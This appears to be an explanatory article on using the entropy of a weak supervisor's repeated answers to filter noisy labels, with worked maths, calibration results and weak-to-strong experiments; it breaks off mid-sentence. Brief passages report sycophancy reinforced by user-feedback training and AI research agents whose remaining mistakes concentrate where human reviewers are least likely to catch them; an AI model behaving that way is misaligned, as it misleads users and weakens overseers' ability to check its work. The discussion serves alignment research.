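# Using predictive entropy to filter noisy weak labels: why low-entropy answers are more often correct and how to set the cutoff

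## Weak labels and the reason to discard some of them

A weak label is an answer from a fallible source, used in place of the true answer to train a machine-learning model. The source is called the weak supervisor and may be a person, a set of rules or another model. The model trained on the labels is called the student and is often more capable than the supervisor. Some weak labels are wrong, and the student can learn these mistakes.

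Entropy filtering is one way to limit the damage. The developer asks the supervisor each question several times and computes the entropy of the answers, which is zero when they all match and grows as they spread over more alternatives. The developer then removes high-entropy questions and their labels from the training set. Computing the entropy requires no true labels, which matters because people mostly use weak labels when true ones are expensive or do not exist.

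### Where weak labels come from

The oldest source of weak labels described here is the hand-written rule. Labelling thousands of examples one at a time is slow, so *Snorkel* (2017) presented a system in which users instead write labelling functions, which are short rules that capture what they know about the subject. Lang, Vijayaraghavan and Sontag (2022), in *Training Subset Selection for Weak Supervision*, give an example from sentiment analysis, the task of telling favourable texts from unfavourable ones. One rule outputs "positive" if the text contains "good", another outputs "negative" if it contains "bad", and each abstains otherwise. A review that contains both words gets conflicting labels, and a review that calls a film "not good" gets the wrong one. A label model then combines the rules' outputs into a single label. The simplest label model takes a majority vote among the rules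 that did not abstain, while more elaborate ones estimate how accurate each rule is and output a probability for every possible answer. The definition in *Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation* (2026) also allows whole models to serve as labelling functions.

A model can also label its own training data. In self-training, a developer trains a model on a small set of true labels, has it predict labels for a large unlabelled set, and trains it again on both. The predicted labels are called pseudo-labels, and most self-training methods already filter them. *CoVar* (2026) describes how the 2020 method FixMatch does this. FixMatch uses an example in training only if the probability the model gives to the most likely class exceeds a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 0.95, an image that the model rates 97% likely to show a cat is kept, and one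 that it rates 60% likely is left out. According to *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Reasoning under Limited Supervision* (2026), the success of self-training depends strongly on how reliable the pseudo-labels are. This is because the model is trained to reproduce any mistakes in them.

Finally, a small model can label training data for a larger, more capable one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2024) introduced this as a research set-up at OpenAI, and most of the evidence on entropy filtering of language-model labels comes from experiments of this form.

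### The weak-to-strong experiment

The researchers start with a dataset whose true answers they know and split it into parts. They fine-tune a small model, the weak supervisor, on one part with the true answers. (Fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already learned from a large body of general text.) The supervisor then predicts answers to the questions in the next part, and these predictions are the weak labels. The researchers fine-tune a larger model, the student, on those questions, using the weak labels as targets instead of the true answers. They then test the student on questions that neither model has seen.

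A score for the student means little without something to compare it with. So the researchers also fine-tune a fresh copy of the large model on the true labels, and its score is the ceiling. Burns and colleagues combine the results into the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor answers 60% of the test questions correctly, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%. The student has closed 10 points of the 20-point gap between the supervisor and the ceiling model, so the PGR is 0.5. The PGR is 0 if the student does no better than its supervisor and 1 if it matches the ceiling model.

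The PGR can also fall below zero. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (Guo and Yang, 2024) used Llama2-7B to supervise Llama2-13B on a test of everyday moral judgement. The supervisor scored 79.0%, the ceiling was 84.2%, and the student ended at 67.2%, for a PGR of −2.25. That figure looks so bad partly because the denominator, the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling, is only about five points. A PGR is hard to interpret without the three accuracies.

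Burns and colleagues found positive PGRs in nearly all their settings. On language tasks, a GPT-4 student with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half the gap. When predicting which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%. They attribute the gains to the large model's earlier training, which already gave it a good grasp of many tasks, so the labels only have to draw out this knowledge rather than teach the task from scratch.

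*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) reports that two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a dataset of chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23 at best. One of the four, training only on confident weak labels, is closely related to entropy filtering. Nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 within five days. When the team tried one of the agents' best methods on a production model, it improved performance by only half a percentage point, which was within the noise, so a high PGR on one pair of models is weak evidence that a method will work on another pair.

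### Why a small model stands in for people

Developers shape today's chatbots largely through human judgement. People rate a model's outputs, and training reinforces the ones they rate highly. This works as long as the raters can tell good outputs from bad. Burns and colleagues give the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code. A reviewer cannot reliably say whether the code is safe to run or does what the user wanted, so the reviewer's verdict is a weak label and the reviewer is a weak supervisor. In the experiments, the small model stands in for the reviewer and the large model for the system under review. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) makes the same substitution.

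The experiments have true labels only because they use tasks with known answers. In the situation they imitate, nobody can do the task reliably, so there are no true labels for training a ceiling model, computing a PGR, or running a filter that checks which weak labels are right. A filter that uses only the supervisor's own answers could still be run there, though it might not help.

Burns and colleagues point out a flaw in substituting small models for human supervisors. Large models are trained on enormous amounts of human writing and may become very good at predicting what people will say, including their errors. They get no comparable training in predicting a small model's errors. The experimental results may therefore be too optimistic about human supervisors, to a degree that depends on the kind of errors in the labels.

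### Random and systematic errors

Take the most harmless case. Each label in a set of yes/no questions has the same chance of being flipped, whatever the question, and the flips are independent of one another. Write η for this chance, the noise rate. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, sets out a classical result about what happens to a learner that picks whichever candidate rule best fits the labels. A rule whose true error rate is r disagrees with a noisy label in two situations: the label is right and the rule is wrong, with probability (1 − η)r, or the label is wrong and the rule is right, with probability η(1 − r). The sum is

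disagreement = η + r(1 − 2η)

With a noise rate of 20%, a perfect rule disagrees with 20% of the labels, and a rule that errs on 10% of questions disagrees with 26%. The perfect rule still fits best at any noise rate below one half, so with enough data the random errors average out. However, the number of examples that guarantees a good result grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2η)², where η is the noise rate, so it is nine times as large at 40% noise as at 20%. If all label errors were of this sort, filtering would do little more than reduce the amount of data needed.

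Most errors in weak labels are systematic. A rule that labels a review positive when it contains the word "good" mislabels every review that says "not good". A student model that learns this pattern fits the labels better than one that answers correctly, so training pushes the student towards the pattern.

Burns and colleagues tested the difference on a set of science questions. They built supervisors that used only some of the features in a larger model's internal representation, and gave the student all of them, so that the student could reproduce each supervisor's mistakes exactly. The students barely improved on their supervisors. The researchers then flipped true answers at random until the labels were only as accurate as those from the earlier supervisors. Students trained on these labels were far more accurate than the labels. In a more extreme test, the researchers added a sentence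 stating the weak label to every question, which made imitation trivial. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002.

The errors of an ordinary small model lie between these extremes. Burns and colleagues often saw a student improve at first and then begin to fit the supervisor's mistakes, sometimes before finishing one pass through the training data. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) formalizes the general principle for linear students, which inherit the part of the supervisor's error that they can represent and filter out the rest. In one of its examples, two supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but a student trained by one ends up with an error of 3 and a student trained by the other ends up with an error of 6.

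Human supervisors make systematic errors too. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) singles out sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user whether or not the user is right. If raters prefer agreement, then "agree" is a simple rule that matches many labels, so a model can easily learn it. An April 2025 update to ChatGPT added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and OpenAI later wrote that such feedback can favour more agreeable answers and had probably amplified the model's sycophancy. Collecting more clicks would not have helped, because users tended to err in the same direction. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) adds a reason to expect worse from AI agents that do research: optimisation concentrates their remaining mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

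Systematic errors are the most important ones for a filter to remove, but entropy detects only some of them. Entropy is high when the supervisor's answers to a type of question vary from query to query, but it is zero when the supervisor gives the same wrong answer every time, so the filter keeps that label.

### From confidence to a filter

A supervisor's confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the supervisor is correct, so that 80% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 80% are correct. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea to free-text answers by sampling many answers to a question, grouping those that mean the same thing, and taking the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. The paper reports that language models were remarkably well calibrated in this sense after pretraining, but became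 poorly calibrated after reinforcement learning to follow instructions, or when they reasoned step by step before answering. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) also warns that after such further training, the probabilities a model gives to each successive piece of text may not be reliable estimates of correctness. Filtering can still work without calibration, as long as the answers with higher confidence are more often correct. For example, a supervisor that is right on 75% of the answers it rates at 90%, and on 55% of those it rates at 60%, is overconfident, but discarding the answers it rates at 60% would still leave a more accurate set of labels.

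The filter uses only that ordering. In Guo and Yang's version, the supervisor answers several variants of each question, with the answer choices reordered or the wording changed, and the entropy of those answers is the question's score. The filter keeps questions that score at or below a cutoff, along with their labels, and removes the rest. The student's fine-tuning is otherwise unchanged. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) treat all of weak-to-strong training as a problem of choosing which labels to trust, but they caution that entropy and similar scores often place high trust in confident errors.

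Lang and colleagues describe the choice as a trade-off between coverage, the amount of weakly labelled data the student trains on, and precision, the accuracy of those labels. For example, if 1,000 questions have labels that are 70% accurate, a student trained on all of them sees 300 wrong labels. If a cutoff keeps the 500 questions with the lowest entropy, and 85% of their labels are correct, the student sees only 75 wrong labels but loses 275 correct ones.

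## How the entropy of a model's answers is measured

To score a question, the developer needs several of the supervisor's answers to it. Guo and Yang get them by changing the prompt slightly each time. Their procedure runs as follows:

1. Write N versions of the question that all have the same correct answer.
2. Put each version to the supervisor, which gives N answers.
3. Group the answers that match. This leaves K distinct answers.
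4. Divide the size of each group by N. The resulting shares, p₁ to p_K, are the answer distribution.
5. Compute the entropy of the shares:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p_K ln p_K)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, so the unit of entropy is the nat. The quantity −ln p measures how surprising an answer is. It is 0 for an answer that always comes up and 1.61 for one that comes up a fifth of the time. Entropy is the average surprise over all the answers.

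In Guo and Yang's example, the supervisor answers a question five times with 2%, 5%, 10%, 10% and 5%. The shares are 0.2 for 2%, 0.4 for 5% and 0.4 for 10%, so

H = 0.2 × 1.609 + 0.4 × 0.916 + 0.4 × 0.916 ≈ 1.05

If a question passes the cutoff, the student trains on all five versions of it, each paired with the supervisor's answer to that version, so a few answers that differ from the majority can end up in the training data.

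### Varying the prompt

For multiple-choice questions, Guo and Yang reorder the options. If the new order is B, C, A, D, the option originally labeled A is now labeled C, so the developer has to match each answer letter to its original option before counting.

When a question is repeated with its options in different orders, entropy should be computed over the content of the answers, not their letters. In *Bits or permutations?*, Khan, L and Misri (2026) rounded the weights of a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, to 4 bits each, which saves memory but damages the model. They asked it which items would be most useful at home during a power failure, and showed the four options in four orders, with each option in each position once. The model chose A every time. Its answers have an entropy of zero when counted by letter, but ln 4, or 1.39, when counted by content, because A was a different option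 each time. The second value is the right one because the model preferred a position, not an option. Before the rounding, the same model had picked the flashlights and batteries in all four orders.

Small models are often this sensitive even with unrounded weights. Khan and colleagues tried eight orderings of each question, and at least one ordering changed the answer on 77% of questions for the 0.6-billion-parameter model and on 55% for a 1.7-billion-parameter model.

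Reordering the options gives a limited number of versions of a question, since four options have 24 possible orders and two options have only two. It also can't be used on questions without options. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Guo and Yang had GPT-4o rewrite each question N times and told it to keep the meaning. They prompt the supervisor to give the number on the first line and an explanation on the second, which makes it easy to compare the numbers alone. The method depends on faithful rewriting, because if GPT-4o changes a quantity by accident, a supervisor that solves both versions correctly gives two different answers, which raises the entropy.

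### The possible scores

Five answers can split in only seven ways:

| Split of the five answers | Entropy H (nats) | H divided by ln K |
|---|---|---|
| 5 alike | 0 | 0 (by convention) |
| 4 + 1 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| 3 + 2 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| 3 + 1 + 1 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| 2 + 2 + 1 | 1.05 | 0.96 |
| 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 | 1.33 | 0.96 |
| all different | 1.61 | 1.00 |

Entropy depends on how all the answers are split. The majority share, a simpler score, is 0.6 whether five answers split 3 + 2 or 3 + 1 + 1, but the entropy is higher for 3 + 1 + 1, where the two dissenting answers also disagree with each other. Five answers allow only a few entropy values, so many questions have the same entropy, which makes it harder to choose a cutoff.

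The highest possible entropy for N answers is ln N, as *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) notes for repeated runs of a model. For five answers, this is about 1.609. A four-option question cannot reach this maximum, because at least two of the five answers must match. A yes/no question can only produce the splits in the first three rows, so in a dataset that mixes the two kinds of question, a cutoff of 0.8 would keep every yes/no question, however evenly the supervisor's answers split.

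Dividing H by the logarithm of the number of options normalises it to a score between 0 and 1, which puts questions with different numbers of options on a common scale. Dividing by ln K, where K is the number of distinct answers in the sample, works less well because it scores a 3 + 2 split higher than a 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 split, as the last column of the table shows. A filter using this score would discard a question with a majority answer before one on which the supervisor gave four different answers. Dividing by the logarithm of a number fixed in advance avoids this problem.

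### Other sources of an answer distribution

The developer can also keep the prompt the same and rely on the randomness in how language models produce text. A model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. When a setting called the temperature is near zero, the software almost always picks the most likely token. Higher temperatures make less likely tokens more probable.

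At a temperature of exactly zero, a model normally gives the same answer each time it is asked a question, so every entropy is zero and the score is useless. At very high temperatures, the model makes mistakes on questions it could otherwise answer. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) found that on trivia questions, a temperature of 0.5 gave the entropy that best separated correct answers from incorrect ones. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) also reports that low temperatures understate uncertainty and high ones add noise, although in its own tests, between 0.3 and 1.0, the usefulness of the signal rose and fell without a clear trend. Since changing the temperature changes the entropies, a cutoff chosen at one temperature does not carry over to another.

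Repeated sampling misses something that prompt variation catches. Suppose a supervisor always answers 5% to one wording of a question and always 10% to another. Sampling either wording many times gives an entropy of zero, while pooling the answers to both gives ln 2, or 0.69. In general,

total entropy = average entropy within a wording + entropy due to the change of wording

and sampling a single prompt measures only the entropy within that wording. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, compared the two approaches at equal cost on 1,000 questions from each of two question-answering datasets. One arm used six paraphrases with one answer each, and the other used six answers to the original wording. Paraphrasing gave uncertainty scores that better separated correct answers from incorrect ones, without lowering accuracy. Their preferred score is a variance and not an entropy,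 but the result favours spending a fixed number of queries on different wordings.

For multiple-choice questions, one query can be enough if the developer can see the model's probabilities. Khan and colleagues take the next-token probabilities of the letters A to D and rescale them to sum to 1. In the unrounded models, the four letters held between 73% and 79% of the total before rescaling. The entropy of these probabilities varies continuously, so ties are rare. But a single query does nothing to reduce the model's bias toward options in a particular position. Averaging the probabilities over four orders, with each option in each position once, raised accuracy by 5.3 points for the smaller model and 3.8 for the larger. Even with averaging, starting from the reversed order changed the final choice on 19% of questions for the smaller model and 15% for the larger.

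Hand-written labelling rules also give a distribution if the label model that combines them outputs a probability for each answer. Lang and colleagues compute the entropy of those probabilities. If the label model is a majority vote and three rules output "positive" against one "negative", the shares are 0.75 and 0.25, and the entropy is 0.56. If only one rule applies to a text, the entropy is zero, the same as if seven rules had applied and agreed. Lang and colleagues found that the probabilities from majority voting were badly miscalibrated, and they recommend a different score for that label model.

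Finally, the same formula works for answers from people, such as five annotators' votes. Guo and Yang suggest this use, since their method doesn't need access to the supervisor's internals. They add that annotators differ in bias and expertise, which the score does not account for. For example, a 4 + 1 split scores 0.50 whether the dissenter is a careless worker or the group's only expert.

### Answers in free text

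Counting matching answers works for letters and numbers but not for sentences, because two sentences can differ in wording and have the same meaning. Entropy computed from token probabilities has the same problem. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) says that token entropy mixes uncertainty about language with uncertainty about facts. If a model splits its probability between "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital", its token entropy is high even though both sentences name the same capital.

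Answer length also distorts token-based scores. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a ten-token answer has a probability of 0.35 and a twenty-token answer has a probability of 0.12. Longer answers therefore tend to raise the entropy. A common remedy is to divide the logarithm of the answer's probability by the number of tokens. Kuhn and colleagues found that this made a large difference on one dataset and none on another, and noted that it has little theoretical justification.

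Their solution is semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning before computing the entropy. Two answers are treated as equivalent if each implies the other in the context of the question. A smaller language model, trained to detect whether one text implies another, checks both directions. The procedure compares each new answer with one member of every existing group and starts a new group if none matches. The researchers labelled 300 pairs of answers by hand to test the model, which classified equivalence correctly 92.7% of the time on one dataset and 95.5% on the other.

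A model might answer "What is the capital of France?" with "Paris" at a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" at 0.4 and "London" at 0.1. The entropy over these three answers is 0.94. Merging the first two, which mean the same thing, gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and lowers the entropy to 0.33. If the second answer had been "Rome", no answers could be merged and the entropy would stay at 0.94.

The original version of semantic entropy weights each group by the probabilities that the model gave to its members. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, added a version that counts the answers in each group, as Guo and Yang do, and found that it worked about as well. Counting is useful for weak labels because the supervisor may be a person or a commercial model whose probabilities aren't available. Across 30 combinations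 of model and task, semantic entropy was higher for a random incorrect answer than for a random correct one 79% of the time, compared with 69% for entropy computed from token probabilities with the length correction and 50% for guessing.

Grouping answers by meaning requires judgement. In one example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model dated the launch of a television service to 1998 in one answer and to 1 October 1998 in others. The model used to compare answers put the year and the full date in separate groups, which raised the entropy even though the answers were compatible.

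These measures can give different confidence scores for the same model. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, converted several of them into confidence scores for Llama-3.1-70B. The model got 48% of the questions with a single correct answer right. Its average confidence on those questions was 72% from the entropy of whole-answer probabilities, 92% with the length correction and 61% from semantic entropy.

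### Errors from small samples

The observed shares only estimate how often the supervisor would give each answer over many queries. Suppose it is evenly split between two answers, for a true entropy of ln 2, or about 0.69. The chance that five independent queries all return the same answer is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 16. When that happens, the measured entropy is zero and the question passes any cutoff. With ten queries, the chance falls to 1 in 512. Milder disagreement is harder to detect. If the supervisor gives one answer 80% of the time and another 20%, all five answers will match in about a third of five-query samples.

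Small samples also lower the estimate on average. For the evenly split supervisor, five answers give a mean entropy of 0.58 instead of the true 0.69. The bias is worse for free text, where many possible answers may not appear in the sample. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) compared entropies from ten answers with a reference value from 100, for five models and four datasets, and found that the usual formula gave values that were too low on average.

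Ecologists face the same problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from a limited number of sightings, and McCabe and colleagues borrow their corrections. One correction uses an estimate of how much of the supervisor's full answer distribution the sample has covered, 1 − f₁/N, where f₁ is the number of answers that appear exactly once and N is the sample size. In the example of 2%, 5%, 10%, 10% and 5%, one answer appears once, so the estimated coverage is 0.8. The Chao–Shen estimator multiplies each answer's share by this coverage and gives extra weight to answers that a small sample could easily have missed. This raises the entropy in the example from 1.05 to 1.36. McCabe and colleagues' own variant reduced the mean squared error for Llama-3.1-8B from 0.68 to 0.45 on one dataset and from 1.68 to 0.80 on another.

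These corrections help a filter less than they seem to. If all five answers match, no answer appears exactly once, so the estimated coverage is 1 and the corrected entropy is still zero. Only more queries can distinguish a supervisor that always gives the same answer from one that happened to do so five times. A bias that lowered every score by a similar amount would not harm the filter, because it uses only the order of the scores.

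### The cost of each label

Labelling 1,000 questions once takes 1,000 queries, and scoring them with five answers each takes 5,000. If the filter discards half of the questions, the developer has made ten queries for each question kept. Guo and Yang list this overhead as a limitation of their method. Paraphrasing also requires running the rewriting model. Semantic entropy adds up to 45 comparisons for ten answers, although Kuhn and colleagues point out that these take little compute next to generating the answers, because the model that compares answers is much smaller than the one that generates them.

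Estimates of how many answers are enough vary widely. Jawad and Caragea (2026) write in *CaliDist* that agreement-based methods typically need 10 to 40 queries per question. Farquhar and colleagues used ten, and Kuhn and colleagues found that fewer than 20 were often sufficient. Three samples per step were enough in *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability*, which tracked entropy through the steps of a model's reasoning and compared the accuracy of solutions in which it moved steadily in one direction with that of the rest. The gap was 22.5 percentage points with three samples per step, 21.9 with five and 21.2 with ten. But this gap is an average over many problems, so it can stay stable even when the scores of individual questions are noisy.

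A developer who runs the supervisor locally can round its weights to reduce the data read per query. Khan and colleagues found that rounding to 6 bits cut this to 39% of the original without reducing accuracy in either of their models. Asking the rounded model a question in four orders then requires reading about as much data as 1.6 queries to the unrounded model.

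## Why answers that agree tend to be correct

When entropy is low, a single answer must take up most of the answer distribution. Filtering by entropy assumes that the supervisor is at least roughly calibrated, so that an answer's share of the distribution is close to its chance of being correct. If that assumption holds, the majority answer to a low-entropy question is probably correct.

### Low entropy means a large majority

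Write m for the majority share, the largest share in the answer distribution. Entropy is the average surprise over all the answers, and the least surprising answer is the most common one, with a surprise of −ln m. An average cannot be smaller than its smallest member, so

H ≥ −ln m, which means that m ≥ e^(−H)

The majority share is at least e^(−H), so an entropy of 0.1 means a share of at least 0.90. The minimum falls to about 0.61 at an entropy of 0.5 and about 0.37 at 1.0. The majority share equals this minimum when all the answers that occur are equally common. For example, two answers with shares of 0.5 each have an entropy of ln 2, and e^(−ln 2) is 0.5.

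Sason and Verdú (2017), in *Arimoto-Rényi Conditional Entropy and Bayesian M-ary Hypothesis Testing*, treat this as a guessing problem. The best guess for an unknown value is the most likely one, which is wrong with probability 1 − m, and this probability is at most 1 − e^(−H). If the supervisor is calibrated, 1 − m is also the error rate of the majority answer.

Guo and Yang's student also trains on the minority answers. If each answer's share equals its chance of being correct, an answer drawn at random is correct with probability p₁² + p₂² + … + p_K². With shares of 0.8 and 0.2, that probability is 0.68, compared with 0.80 for the majority answer, so training only on majority answers gives cleaner labels. The sum of squares is also at least e^(−H), so this lower bound on accuracy holds for both ways of choosing the label.

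### Tighter limits on accuracy

The guarantee of e^(−H) is often far too pessimistic. Better limits come from asking how much entropy a given majority share allows.

The entropy is highest when the other answers divide the remainder equally. If a question has M options and ε = 1 − m is the share of answers that differ from the majority, then

H ≤ h(ε) + ε ln(M − 1), where h(ε) = −ε ln ε − (1 − ε) ln(1 − ε)

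This is Fano's inequality, where h(ε) is the uncertainty about whether an answer will match the majority, and ε ln(M − 1) is the most that uncertainty among the other M − 1 options can add.

The entropy is lowest when the remainder is as concentrated as possible. If the majority share m is at least one half, a single rival can take all of the remainder, so H ≥ h(ε). If m is between a third and a half, no rival can take more than m, so the lowest entropy comes from two answers with shares of m and a third with 1 − 2m. The pattern continues for smaller majorities. Hu and Xing (2013) report in *A New Approach of Deriving Bounds between Entropy and Error* that Fano proposed his inequality in 1952 and published it in 1961. They also report that the literature credits the opposite bound to Kovalevskij in 1965, and that several others found such bounds independently over the next five years.

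Take a question with four options and an entropy of 0.5. The largest possible majority share is 0.88, with 0.04 for each of the other options. The smallest is 0.80, with a single rival at 0.20. The majority answer of a calibrated supervisor is therefore correct between 80% and 88% of the time. At an entropy of 1.0, the extremes are 0.67 with three rivals at 0.11, and two answers tied at 0.43 with a third at 0.14. The same calculation gives these limits for other values:

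| Entropy H (nats) | Simple guarantee, e^(−H) | Lowest accuracy if calibrated | Highest accuracy if calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| 1.25 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.49 |

An entropy close to zero indicates the majority share precisely, but an entropy in the middle of the range does so poorly. Every four-option question with an entropy of 0.5 or less has a larger majority share than every one with an entropy of 0.75 or more. If two questions have entropies of 0.7 and 0.9, either could have the larger majority share. The lowest accuracy falls steeply between 0.5 and 0.75 because two answers can tie at an entropy of ln 2, or about 0.69.

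These limits apply to one question at a time. A developer who knows only the average entropy of a set of questions has a weaker guarantee. Sason and Verdú give the version for averages, which for error rates up to one half is

error rate ≤ average entropy / (2 ln 2)

An average entropy of 0.5 therefore allows an expected accuracy as low as 64%, well below the 80% for a single question with the same entropy. This happens when the supervisor splits evenly between two answers on 72% of the questions and is unanimous on the rest. This is a reason to apply the cutoff to each question rather than to the average of a batch.

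### Why the shares might match the accuracy

The limits on the majority share hold for any set of answers, correct or not, so only calibration links them to accuracy. *Analytical Bounds between Entropy and Error Probability in Binary Classifications* (Hu and Xing, 2012) shows why classifiers need a comparable assumption. It measures entropy as the uncertainty about the true class that remains once the classifier's output is known. Fano's lower bound on the error rate holds for every classifier, but the usual upper bound holds only for a classifier that makes the best possible use of its information. For example, a classifier that always swaps the two classes has an entropy of zero and an error rate of 100%.

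When a language model's answers agree, the usual reason to expect them to be correct is that a problem has many possible wrong answers but only one right one. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* that different correct lines of reasoning arrive at the same final answer, while faulty ones are less likely to agree with each other. They had models write 40 solutions to each problem and took the most common answer. On GSM8K, this raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a large Google model, from 56.5% for a single solution to 74.4%.

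We would expect such a gain if the model's errors are spread over many different answers. If a model gives the correct answer to a problem 40% of the time and each of six wrong answers 10% of the time, a single answer is usually wrong, but the most common of 40 answers is almost always right. If the wrong answers were all the same, that answer would win the vote with 60%.

The researchers also weighted each PaLM solution by the probability the model gave it, adjusted for length, and accuracy on GSM8K was almost unchanged at 74.1%. The probabilities were too similar to help separate good solutions from bad ones. Agreement between solutions provided information about correctness that a single solution's probability did not.

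Voting helped the weakest model tested, UL2-20B, much less: its accuracy rose from 4.1% to 7.3% on the same problems. Agreement among a supervisor's answers helps little when the supervisor rarely finds the correct one.

### How pretraining could produce calibration

Nakkiran and colleagues offer a more formal reason. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text and incurs a penalty of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the text that came next. Suppose the model is correct only 60% of the time on questions where its most common answer has a share of 70%. It could then reduce its average penalty by making that answer somewhat less likely on all such questions, however the answer is worded. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense if and only if no such adjustment would reduce the penalty.

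The rest of the argument is a conjecture with partial proofs. It assumes that pretraining finds any improvement that is easy for the model to learn. This improvement is easy to learn only if the model can predict the distribution of its answers before it writes the first word. That is plausible for a question about the capital of France, but much less so for a long calculation whose result the model cannot predict in advance.

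Their experiments mostly fit the theory. In more than 650 tests on models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, size made little difference to the calibration of pretrained models that answered directly, and even those with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated. This matters for weak labels because the supervisor is often a small model.

The type of training after pretraining also matters. The theory extends to supervised fine-tuning, which uses the same penalty as pretraining, but not to training that rewards preferred answers. The researchers compared three versions of Mistral-7B and found that the pretrained version and the one with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the one also trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. A supervisor fine-tuned on correct answers, as in most weak-to-strong experiments, is therefore a better candidate for entropy filtering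 than an off-the-shelf chatbot.

Other work also finds that chatbot training harms calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of six models. Instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% on average but raised calibration error, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy, by 13.1%. Formatting the questions as a chat added another 2.74%. *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency* (Lyu et al., 2025) tested agreement-based confidence scores for eleven models on nine reasoning datasets and also found that instruction tuning makes calibration harder.

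The evidence on whether step-by-step reasoning improves calibration is mixed. Lyu and colleagues found that calibration improved when a model wrote an explanation, whereas Nakkiran and colleagues found that this made pretrained models underconfident on mathematics. On GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always correct even though its share of the answers was well below 1.

An overconfident supervisor gives wrong answers with low entropy, so the filter keeps them, while an underconfident supervisor causes the filter to discard correct labels. The upper limits in the table can reveal underconfidence. For example, if 90% of the majority answers to four-option questions with an entropy of 1.0 are correct, the supervisor cannot be calibrated, because the limit is 67%.

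### A toy model of knowing and guessing

Suppose a supervisor answers each four-option question five times. It knows the answer to 60% of the questions and always gets those right, and on the other 40% it picks an option at random each time. Without filtering by agreement, 70% of its majority answers are correct, which is the 60% it knows plus a quarter of the rest.

Now keep only the questions with unanimous answers. Five guesses all match with probability 4 × (1/4)⁵, or 1 in 256, and a quarter of these matches are correct. The label accuracy is

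(0.6 + 0.4/1024) / (0.6 + 0.4/256) ≈ 0.998

The filter raises label accuracy from 70% to 99.8% and keeps 60% of the questions. With fewer queries, more answers would agree by chance and pass the filter. Unanimous answers would be 89% correct with two queries and 97% correct with three.

This supervisor is perfectly calibrated when each question is asked many times, because its majority share equals its accuracy. Both are 1 on questions it always answers correctly and 0.25 on questions where it guesses. With only five samples, the share can be misleading. If four of the five answers agree, the observed share is 0.8, but the one different answer means the supervisor must have been guessing, so the majority answer has only a 25% chance of being correct.

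Next, give the supervisor some repeated errors, which are wrong answers that it gives on all or nearly all queries. It now knows 50% of the answers, has a fixed misconception about 10% of the questions, and guesses on 40%. Unanimous answers are correct with probability

(0.5 + 0.4/1024) / (0.6 + 0.4/256) ≈ 0.832

The filter still helps, since only 60% of the unfiltered majority answers are correct. But almost all of the remaining errors are misconceptions, which extra queries do not remove. Even with unlimited queries, accuracy would rise only to 0.5/0.6, or 83.3%.

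Each supervisor repeats one answer every time on 60% of the questions and guesses on the other 40%, so their entropies have the same distribution. A developer without true labels cannot tell from the entropies which supervisor produced them, even though about one in six retained labels is wrong for one supervisor and about one in 500 for the other. Real models also give the same wrong answer repeatedly.

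Many errors fall between a random guess and a fixed misconception. Suppose the first supervisor always gives the correct answer on 60% of the questions and favours one option on each of the rest. It picks the favoured option 70% of the time and each of the other three 10% of the time, and the favoured option is correct on a quarter of these questions. It will then give five matching answers on 17% of the remaining questions, and the accuracy of unanimous answers drops from 99.8% to 92%. More queries help in this case, and ten would raise the accuracy to 99%.

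### Entropy, majority share and margin

If a supervisor is calibrated, so that a majority answer with share m is correct with probability m, the best way to rank questions is by m. However many questions the developer keeps, swapping a kept question for a discarded one with a larger majority share would raise the expected number of correct labels. Entropy gives a different ranking because it also depends on how the minority answers are split, which doesn't affect the majority answer's chance of being correct.

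A third score is the margin, the majority share minus the share of the next most common answer. The three scores disagree on these four distributions:

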